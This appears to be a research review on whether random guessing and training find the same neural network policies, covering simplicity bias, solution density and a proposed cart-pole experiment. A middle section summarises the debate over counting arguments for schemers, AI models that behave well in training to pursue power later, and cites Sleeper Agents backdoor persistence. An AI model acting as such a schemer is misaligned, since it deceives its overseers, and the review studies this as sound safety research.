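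Virtually all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. In networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian units, complexity rose sharply as depth or weight size increased. Small weights and residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, lowered complexity. Layer normalization, which rescales the values within a layer, nearly removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together raised complexity, but the number of units per layer had no effect. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias toward low frequencies. With random weights, it computed functions that looked like white noise, and it was practically useless even after training.

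Oller and colleagues used tanh units in their control experiments, so the scale of the weights probably affected which policies they drew as well as how many succeeded. Scale matters much less for the ReLU units in the Atari networks. Language models are usually transformers, which use attention to multiply signals together, but Teney and colleagues found that transformers with random weights still produce simple sequences.

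Another kind of simplicity bias concerns the order in which networks learn. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, edited photographs so that simple statistics, such as the average brightness of each pixel, matched those of another category. Early in training, image classifiers put the edited photographs in that other category, but later they relied on more complex patterns. This is evidence about what networks learn first, but it doesn't measure how much of parameter space each function occupies.

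### What researchers have measured on policies

In *SimBa*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) applied the frequency measure to reinforcement learning architectures. Their simplicity score is the average of 1/c(f) over 100 randomly initialized networks. Their architecture, also called SimBa, combines residual connections, layer normalization and the same observation rescaling as augmented random search.

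They trained the networks to control simulated humanoids and dogs. Compared with a plain network, adding residual connections raised the average return by 50 points, adding layer normalization raised it by 150, and using all the components together raised it by 550. The correlation between simplicity score and return was 0.54 across 12 architectures of nearly equal size, and 0.79 among those that rescaled observations.

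These correlations are weak evidence that a simplicity bias produces better policies. Eight of the 12 architectures were variants of SimBa, and SimBa's components can also make training more stable. Removing the rescaling step raised the simplicity score but lowered the return. Training uses two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. Enlarging the critic generally improved performance, while enlarging the actor tended to reduce it. Much of the benefit may therefore come from better reward estimates.

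The score measures functions of two artificial inputs, each between −100 and 100, not functions of a robot's observations. The inputs lie on a grid with 300 divisions along each side, so neighbouring points are about 0.67 apart. In cart-pole, the pole's angle stays within 0.21 radians of upright, so its whole range would fit between two neighbouring grid points. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that uniform inputs may misrepresent the effect of rescaling observations.

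| Source | Networks | Inputs | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valle Pérez and colleagues | Random classifiers | Seven yes-or-no values, or photographs | How often each function or labelling comes up, and how simple it is |
| Teney and colleagues | Random networks of many designs | Mostly a grid of two numbers | Complexity of the output |
| Lee and colleagues | Random networks, then trained policies | A grid of two numbers, then robot observations | Simplicity before training, return afterwards |
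| Elliott and colleagues | Trained policies | A mouse's view of a grid | How fast the volume around each policy shrinks |

None of these experiments drew random policies, kept those with high returns and recorded which policies they were. The mouse experiment of Elliott and colleagues comes closest to linking a policy's simplicity to its volume, but it examined the parameter space around trained networks rather than a random sample of networks.

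### Simple rules and complicated episodes

A policy's function is applied many times over an episode, and each action changes the next observation, so a simple function can produce complicated behaviour. Suppose an agent on a line between 0 and 1 always moves from its position x to 4x(1 − x). The graph of this rule is a smooth curve with a single hump, but the agent's path looks random. Two agents that start a millionth apart are in unrelated places after about 20 steps. Augmented random search found linear policies, which are also simple functions, and some of them made robots hop or walk backwards.

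A complex function can also produce simple behavior. In MountainCar, a network might respond in a complicated way to positions near the goal but push too weakly to reach them. The car then rocks at the bottom of the valley, and most of the function's complexity never affects the episode.

A goal that is easy to describe can require a complicated function. A policy that follows the instruction "go to the coin" from an image has to recognise the coin anywhere on the screen, whereas a policy that always moves right can ignore the image. A bias toward simple functions therefore favours always moving right, even though the two descriptions are about equally short.

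### Equal densities, different goals

An invented example shows how solution density can stay the same while the prior over goals changes. An agent chooses whether to move left or right. It observes the direction of a coin, c, and the direction of the end of the level, e, each equal to +1 for right and −1 for left. It moves right if

a·w₁·c + w₂·e

is positive, and left otherwise. The weights w₁ and w₂ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The positive number a is fixed, and sets how strongly the coin affects the decision.

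In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so c = e. The policy succeeds if a·w₁ + w₂ is positive. Half of all weight settings meet this condition, whatever a is, because the normal distribution is symmetric around zero.

If the coin is now on the opposite side from the end of the level, a policy that succeeded in training follows the coin when a·w₁ is greater than w₂. The policies that both succeed in training and follow the coin are those with a·w₁ greater than the absolute value of w₂. Their settings form a wedge with an angle of 2·arctan(a) in the plane of the two weights, while all the successful settings form a half-plane with an angle of π. The share of successful policies that follow the coin is therefore 2·arctan(a)/π.

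| a | Solution density in training | Successful policies that follow the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 80% |
| 10 | 50% | 94% |

The same weights can even give different goals. With w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.8, the agent heads for the end of the level if a is 1 and for the coin if a is 3. The training return is perfect in both cases.

If we change the training levels so that some of them separate the two cues, and count only reaching the coin as success, every policy that passes follows the coin. The solution density then falls to 25 percent when a is 1 and to 40 percent when a is 3.

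A commenter on Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) describes work in which Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game with the same ambiguity. When the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, the agent learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. One could measure the conditioned prior directly, without training, by guessing the weights of small networks, keeping those that succeed with the coin at the end, and then testing them with the coin moved.

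### The dispute over counting arguments

Some researchers use the number of possible goals to predict which goals advanced AI systems will learn. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers whether training will produce schemers, which are models that behave well in training only as a means of pursuing some other goal later, for example by gaining power. Carlsmith sets out a counting argument. Its first premise is that a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. Its second is that a schemer can have a very wide range of long-term goals, because good behaviour in training is a useful strategy for nearly all of them. The conclusion is that there are "more" schemers among the models with high reward, so training will probably select one, other things being equal.

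Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so without a reason to think training avoids them, we should give substantial weight to the possibility that it becomes one. In reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith compares this to guessing where someone ate in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants and about 100 others. A Chinese restaurant is a reasonable guess, even though people don't choose restaurants uniformly at random.

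Belrose and Pope respond that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks can't generalise. They cite a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. Nearly all of the functions that fit those examples give wrong answers to most of the other 100 million or so problems, yet trained networks do generalise. Other researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data but fail on new data, so such networks do exist. Belrose and Pope conclude that having no reason to favour any possibility doesn't justify treating them all as equally likely.

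They also reject the assumption that a network contains a separate goal that training could set to almost anything. In their view, a network learns many rules of behaviour, and a goal is a convenient description of the result. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

The evidence on random networks supports their objection to counting functions. In the classifier that Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled, some functions were vastly more probable than others. In the coin example, two policies succeed in training, so counting gives each a 50 percent probability, but 80 percent of the successful weights produce the coin-following policy when a is 3. Counting is therefore unreliable, but this doesn't show that schemers are rare.

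Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, agrees in a comment on the essay that counting functions doesn't work, and proposes counting programs instead. If the bits of an infinitely long program are chosen at random, a behaviour that requires n particular bits and leaves the rest free has probability 2^−n. Fitting a straight line requires fewer particular bits than memorising every point, so this prior favours the line and correctly predicts generalisation.

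Hubinger then applies the same prior to a model made up of a picture of the world, a search procedure and an objective. Suppose an aligned model requires fixing 30 bits of the objective, while a deceptive model requires fixing only 20, because any long-term objective will do. A deceptive model is then 2^10, or 1,024, times as probable as an aligned one. This conclusion depends on the premise that making an objective long-term takes fewer bits than making it aligned. Hubinger acknowledges that this premise is contestable and that the three-part model isn't realistic.

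One of the essay's authors replies that program length is a poor guide to neural networks, and that treating shorter programs as more likely is already a substantial assumption. The results of Valle Pérez and colleagues and of Teney and colleagues fit the general idea that simpler functions often occupy a larger share of parameter space. But they measured the simplicity of outputs, while Hubinger's premise concerns the number of bits needed to specify an objective. Testing that premise by random sampling is impractical, because a random draw would almost never produce a network capable of scheming.

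Belrose and Pope make their own simplicity argument. Networks tend to compute functions that change slowly with their inputs, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it is no longer supervised. The evidence for this is also indirect. The bias towards slowly changing functions depends on the architecture, and a small change in the raw input can produce a large change in the features that later layers use.

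Hubinger cites the Sleeper Agents experiments, in which large models kept a hidden behaviour through safety training but small ones did not. A critic in the discussion points out that the researchers had deliberately trained the behaviour in. The experiments show that such behaviour can persist, but they don't show that it takes up a large share of the weights or would arise by itself.

In the discussion, a commenter used the coin game to argue that the existence of many alternative policies isn't enough to predict failure, since training produced the intended policy even though countless strange ones also fit the levels with a moved coin. Another participant answered that unintended generalisations could still outweigh intended ones after weighting by probability. The coin result is evidence against the simple count but not against this weighted version, because we can't infer the weights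 for more complex goals from one game.

Later work puts more emphasis on the bias of the learning process. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that several goals can fit the same training rewards, and that inductive biases, a learning method's built-in preferences, determine which goals generalise. It rates one route to deceptive models as very unlikely to plausible, depending on those biases and on how people use the model.

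*You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that training might settle on a simpler, less aligned solution even when the data make aligned behaviour the unique optimum. In the mouse experiment, training often paused at the simpler policy of heading for the usual corner but then moved on. This is stronger evidence that networks find such shortcuts than that they stay there.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) returns to the sampling distribution with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how often a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. A "random" chord or a "random" goal therefore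 has no definite meaning until one specifies how to sample it.

A commenter replies that friendly goals would be rare under almost any distribution that doesn't build them in, and suggests considering every possible setting of a huge network's weights in a given number format. That space is finite, but a uniform draw from it would look nothing like the starting weights of a real network. Computers space such numbers more densely near zero, and in the common 32-bit format about three quarters of them are smaller in size than a billionth or larger than a billion.

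The post's author calls the commenter's distribution a reasonable starting point, but points out that a selection process can make a rare feature common. Very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse might produce one with legs, yet evolution has produced legs many times. The author still thinks counting arguments provide some evidence, but weaker evidence the less the imagined draw resembles the way people train these systems.

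## Whether training finds the policies that fill the most volume

The prior over policies predicts what random guessing will find. Using it to predict what training will find also requires assuming that training finds each successful policy about as often as guessing would. Under that assumption, if 80 percent of the successful weight settings implement one rule, about 80 percent of successful training runs should end with that rule.

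Most tests of this assumption use image classifiers, with a perfect score on the training examples in place of a high return. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, put it as

P_SGD(f | S) ≈ P_B(f | S).

The left side is the probability that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, ends at the function f after fitting the training set S. The right side is the probability that a randomly drawn network that fits S computes f.

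Chiang, Ni and colleagues proposed a looser idea, the volume hypothesis, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023). They suggested that, among the networks that fit the training data, those that do well on new data fill far more volume than those that do badly, so almost any method that fits the training data will find a good one. The volume hypothesis could be true even if the equation is false, because two methods can be equally accurate on new images and still make different mistakes.

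### Evidence from classifiers

Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network on each of several two-category classification tasks. They usually stopped each run after the first full pass through the data that ended with perfect training accuracy. They identified a function by the labels it gave to a set of test examples, and counted how often training produced each one. To estimate how often random guessing would find each function, they used Gaussian processes, which describe random networks exactly only when the layers are infinitely wide.

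The two probabilities were closely correlated for several architectures and variants of SGD, although P_B varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude between functions. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the bias of random networks is the main reason trained networks generalise, and that the choice of optimiser makes a smaller difference. However, the direct comparisons covered only functions that training had found, so they could miss a function that fills a lot of volume but that training avoids.

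Chiang and colleagues guessed the weights of LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 until a network correctly classified all the training images, of which there were between 2 and 32, from two categories. Such a network can fit the training images and still get 10,000 test images wrong, yet the guessed networks were about as accurate on new images as those trained with SGD. In their slides, Chiang and colleagues add that this holds only when the networks compared have similar training loss, measured after rescaling the weights. Without grouping networks by loss, SGD does much better.

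Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the match between SGD and guessing to the scale of SGD's starting weights. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, and starting weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6 percent on new images and guessing averaged 82.8 percent. With a standard, smaller scale, SGD reached 96.3 percent and guessing stayed about the same. Large starting weights give large outputs, so the loss is close to zero as soon as every training image is classified correctly, and SGD almost stops changing the weights. The scale doesn't affect guessing, because rescaling a layer of this network never changes its answers. The volumes are therefore the same at both scales, even though SGD's results differ by about 13 points.

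Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guessing that already fitted the training images. Accuracy on new images rose in almost every case, so SGD keeps moving toward less typical networks after it has fitted the data. This may partly explain why Mingard and colleagues found a closer match, since they usually stopped training as soon as the network got every training example right.

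Widening the network helped SGD but not guessing, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made guessing worse and either hurt SGD or left it unchanged, so they attribute the effect of depth mainly to the architecture.

All these guessing experiments used at most 32 training images, because the chance of guessing a network that fits falls quickly as images are added. Pakman and colleagues used up to 600 with a random walk through networks whose weights take only two values. For their basic architecture, the table compares the most common test accuracy among all networks that fit the training images and the test accuracy after gradient descent, both in percent. MNIST contains handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing.

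| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, trained | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of training generally shrinks as the data grow. The gap in percentage points does shrink, partly because both methods have less room to improve. The trend is less clear in the ratio of mistakes. On MNIST, random networks made 1.7 times as many mistakes as trained ones with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. When training used small batches of images, the ratio fell on both datasets.

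Other physics-based estimates support the volume hypothesis more strongly. According to Pakman and colleagues, Yang and colleagues found that, for many models trained on larger datasets, the typical network with a low training loss did at least as well on new data as one trained with carefully tuned SGD. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) reports a similar advantage for typical networks in a small example.

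### What the proofs cover

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that random ReLU networks can generalise without any help from an optimiser. They consider weights drawn uniformly from all settings, within fixed limits, that fit n training examples. If a smaller network with width w and depth d can explain the data, the chance of a wrong answer on a new example is at most about

w·d·W·D / n,

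where W and D are the width and depth of the full network, and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. The small network can be embedded in the large one in a great many ways, and together these copies fill far more volume than the networks that fit the examples but generalise badly. For example, if w is 10, d is 3, W is 1,000 and D is 10, the product is 300,000, while the full network has about ten million weights. The theorem shows that guessing works when there is enough data. It doesn't compare guessing with training.

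*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) proves that guessing can do worse than gradient descent. The task is to reconstruct a large table of numbers with a simple structure from a limited set of measurements, using a product of weight matrices. As the matrices get wider, guesses that fit the measurements become no better on everything else than a single random draw that ignores the measurements. Earlier theorems show that gradient descent does well on the same problem. Adding layers, however, improves guessing until it is perfect. The result on width covers activation functions such as tanh, but not ReLU.

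Teney and colleagues add that how well guessing works depends on the architecture. They reproduced the results of Chiang and colleagues with a different loss function, but not with their own network, which has no bias toward simple functions.

Fan and colleagues compared networks trained on all of MNIST with networks trained on a small part of it. Weights trained on all of MNIST also fit any small part, but training on the small part alone never reaches them. Measured by training loss on the small part, the region around them is much smaller than the region around the weights that this training produces. Training thus seems to favour large regions even when a small one generalises better. In some cases on two other tasks, one of them modular arithmetic, training ended in the smaller region. This could still fit the volume hypothesis if there are many such regions.

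The classifier evidence therefore supports a connection between volume and what training finds, but it does not support equating the two. The starting scale, the width and the stopping time can all change the result of training more than they change the volumes.

### Policy information capacity

In reinforcement learning, *Policy Information Capacity* tests whether random untrained policies can predict how well training will go. Its first measure, policy information capacity (PIC), is the mutual information between the weights Θ and the return R:

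I(R; Θ) = H(R) − E[H(R | Θ = θ)].

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the return when the weights are unknown, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains once they are known. PIC is high when returns differ between policies but vary little between episodes of the same policy. For normally distributed returns, the paper proves a limit on how often one picks the worse of two policies after testing both for a fixed number of episodes. A high PIC suggests that such mistakes are rare, which should help any method that learns by comparing policies.

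Policy-optimal information capacity (POIC) replaces the return with a yes-or-no variable O, which marks an episode as optimal with probability

P(O = 1) = exp((r − r_max)/η).

Here r is the episode's return, r_max is the highest possible return, and η is a "temperature" that sets how often an episode with a lower return counts as optimal. If r_max is 200 and η is 50, an episode with a return of 200 always counts as optimal, one with 150 counts 37 percent of the time, and one with 0 counts 2 percent of the time. For each task, the researchers choose the η that makes POIC largest.

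POIC is closely related to solution density. Suppose every policy either always succeeds or always fails, and O marks success. Then POIC depends only on the density p:

POIC = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit when p is 50 percent, 0.19 bits when p is 3 percent and about 0.00002 bits when p is one in a million. If success depended on luck alone, POIC would be zero however often policies succeeded. On hard tasks a random sample contains no successes, and the estimate comes from the partial credit that η gives to poor returns, so it measures how strongly the weights affect those returns rather than how common good policies are.

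Both estimates come from the 56,000 guessed networks per task, which cover 56 combinations of architecture and sampling distribution. Each network ran for 1,000 episodes. The researchers then compared the estimates with trained agents' average scores, scaled to make tasks comparable. The tasks included the classic control tasks, the MuJoCo robots and three tasks from another simulated control suite, including catching a ball in a cup.

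POIC had a correlation of 0.81 with the trained scores, but with only about a dozen tasks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. The variance and entropy of the guessed returns had correlations of 0.37 and −0.35 with the trained scores. PIC predicted trained scores less well than POIC, and had a correlation of 0.40 with the average scores of the guessed networks.

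In a separate test, the researchers tried 16 reward functions on each of two goal-reaching tasks. Both measures tended to be higher for reward functions with which a policy-gradient method learned better. The researchers acknowledge that the estimates depend on the sampling distribution and may not apply later in training, because they describe the region where training starts.

These correlations involve trained agents' scores, so they don't show which of the high-scoring policies an agent learns. In the invented coin example, half of all weight settings succeed in training for every value of a, and each setting either always succeeds or always fails. POIC based on success is therefore exactly 1 bit for every a, while the share of successful policies that follow the coin ranges from 20 to 94 percent. Even a perfect correlation between POIC and learnability would be equally compatible with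 training that favours the more common of the two policies and training that favours the rarer one.

### What DQN's failure on Frostbite shows

On Frostbite, random search scored 1,164 points and DQN scored 797, although Such and colleagues estimate that DQN used about five times as much computation while training on fewer frames. A method that picked by volume among the weight settings that score at least 1,164 would always reach that score, so DQN's training did not pick weights this way.

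This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it may seem, because the hypothesis concerns runs that succeed, and DQN didn't succeed by this standard. Among policies that pass a lower threshold, DQN might still tend to find the ones that fill the most volume. If higher scores are much rarer than lower ones, most policies that pass a threshold of 700 score only slightly above it, so an average of 797 would not be surprising.

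DQN also adjusts its weights to predict future reward, not to raise the score directly. Doubling all the weights of the guessed network that builds igloos would change every output but leave its play the same. As predictions of reward, the network's outputs are almost certainly wrong, so DQN would change its weights even though it plays well. The relevant volume for DQN is therefore the volume of networks that predict reward accurately, which random search on scores doesn't measure.

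DQN scored far higher than random search on some games, but that result also doesn't show whether training finds the policies that fill the most volume. A training method can reach policies that are extremely rare among all weight settings and still find each of them with probability proportional to its volume.

### How training can depart from volume

A classifier sees the same training images whatever its weights are, but an agent's policy determines which situations it sees. The agent may therefore never get the experience that would lead it to a good policy, even if that policy fills a lot of volume. In Frostbite, the guessed policy took a series of 17 actions to build its first igloo. If an agent exploring at random had a one in four chance of getting each action right, it would complete the series about once in 17 billion attempts.

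Elliott and colleagues describe an ideal learner without this problem. It gives each weight setting w a probability proportional to

φ(w) · exp(−n·Gₙ(w)),

where φ is the sampling distribution, n is the number of episodes seen so far and Gₙ(w) is the estimated regret. The episodes may come from other policies, so the learner reweights each one by how much more or less likely w was to take the same actions. Suppose an old policy chose four actions with probability 0.5 each, and w would choose each with probability 0.9. That episode then counts 1.8⁴, or about 10, times as much. The correction makes the estimate right on average, provided the old policies had some chance of producing every episode that w can produce. In a finite set of episodes, a success that never occurred still can't count.

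The ideal learner weighs volume against performance. After a large number of episodes n, the log probability it gives a region is roughly −nG − λ log n, where G is the regret there and λ is the local learning coefficient. In the mouse experiment, λ was on average 98 higher for the policy that heads for the corner than for the one that moves up or left at random. If the corner policy's regret were 0.1 lower per episode, the learner would still favour the simpler policy until it had seen about 8,900 episodes. Ordinary training went through the policies in the order this theory predicts, from simple ones with high regret to complex ones with low regret. This is evidence that volume plays a role in reinforcement learning, but Elliott and colleagues did not test whether successful runs end at each policy as often as guessing would.

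Rewards can also lead training away from a good policy. Such and colleagues built a maze in which a robot earns more reward the closer it gets to the goal in a straight line, but heading straight for the goal leads into a dead end. DQN, evolution strategies, the genetic algorithm and a policy-gradient method all got stuck. The genetic algorithm reached the goal when it ignored the reward and selected networks that ended up in places earlier networks had not. The parameter space therefore contains policies that reach the goal, and changing the selection rule changed which policies the search found, even though the volume each policy fills stayed the same.

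Even with complete data and an accurate reward, the policy that training finds depends on the path the weights take from their starting values. Suppose gradient training improves the coin agent's chance of success on levels where the coin is always at the end. Success then depends only on a·w₁ + w₂, so every update moves the weights in the same direction, (a, 1).

Half of the random starting points already succeed, so if training stops at the first success, they don't move, and they follow the coin as often as guessed policies do. The other half stop just past the boundary of the successful region, where a·w₁ is almost exactly −w₂. By symmetry, half of these follow the coin. If training continues for long enough, the starting point no longer affects the result unless a is 1. The weights end up close to a multiple of (a, 1), and the agent follows the coin if a is greater than 1 and the end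 of the level if a is less than 1.

| a | Guessing | Training, stopped at first success | Training, continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 20% | 35% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 80% | 65% | 100% |
| 10 | 94% | 72% | 100% |

The table gives the share of successful agents that follow the coin. Volume correctly predicts which policy is more common, but not how common it is. The bias is weaker than the volumes predict when training stops early, and stronger when training runs long.

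### A direct test

Researchers could test the hypothesis on policies by adapting the method of Peleg and Hein. Cart-pole is a convenient task, because about 3 percent of random linear networks last 200 steps. One could proceed as follows:

1. Draw random networks until 1,000 of them pass, which should take about 33,000 draws.
2. Draw new starting weights from the same distribution and train them until 1,000 networks pass. Save each network at its first pass and again after much more training.
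3. Run all the saved networks in situations that training left out, such as a longer pole, a start near the edge of the track, or episodes of 2,000 steps.
4. Record their actions on one fixed list of observations, and count how often each pattern of actions occurs among guessed and trained networks.

Both groups would have to pass the same test over the same number of episodes. Trained networks will probably score higher on average, so one should also compare guessed and trained networks with equal returns. Otherwise a difference in skill could be mistaken for a difference in the kind of policy. With 1,000 networks in each group, the rates of a given behaviour would rarely differ by more than about 4 percentage points by chance alone.

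For the linear network, we can also compare the policies themselves. Each policy is a direction in four-dimensional space, so if the hypothesis is right, training and guessing should produce the same distribution of successful directions. Many policies that last 200 steps may let the cart drift slowly toward the edge. If training finds fewer of these than guessing does, estimates based on volume will understate how well trained policies cope with longer episodes.

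A small game with a coin would test policies' goals rather than their skill. The agents would train with the coin always at the end of the level, and the researchers would then move it. Repeating the experiment with several training methods, initial weight scales and numbers of training levels would show whether the gap between guessing and training depends on the same factors as in classifiers. *Policy Information Capacity* and Such and colleagues already compare the scores of guessed and trained policies on the same tasks. This experiment would also compare how policies with equal scores behave when the task changes.
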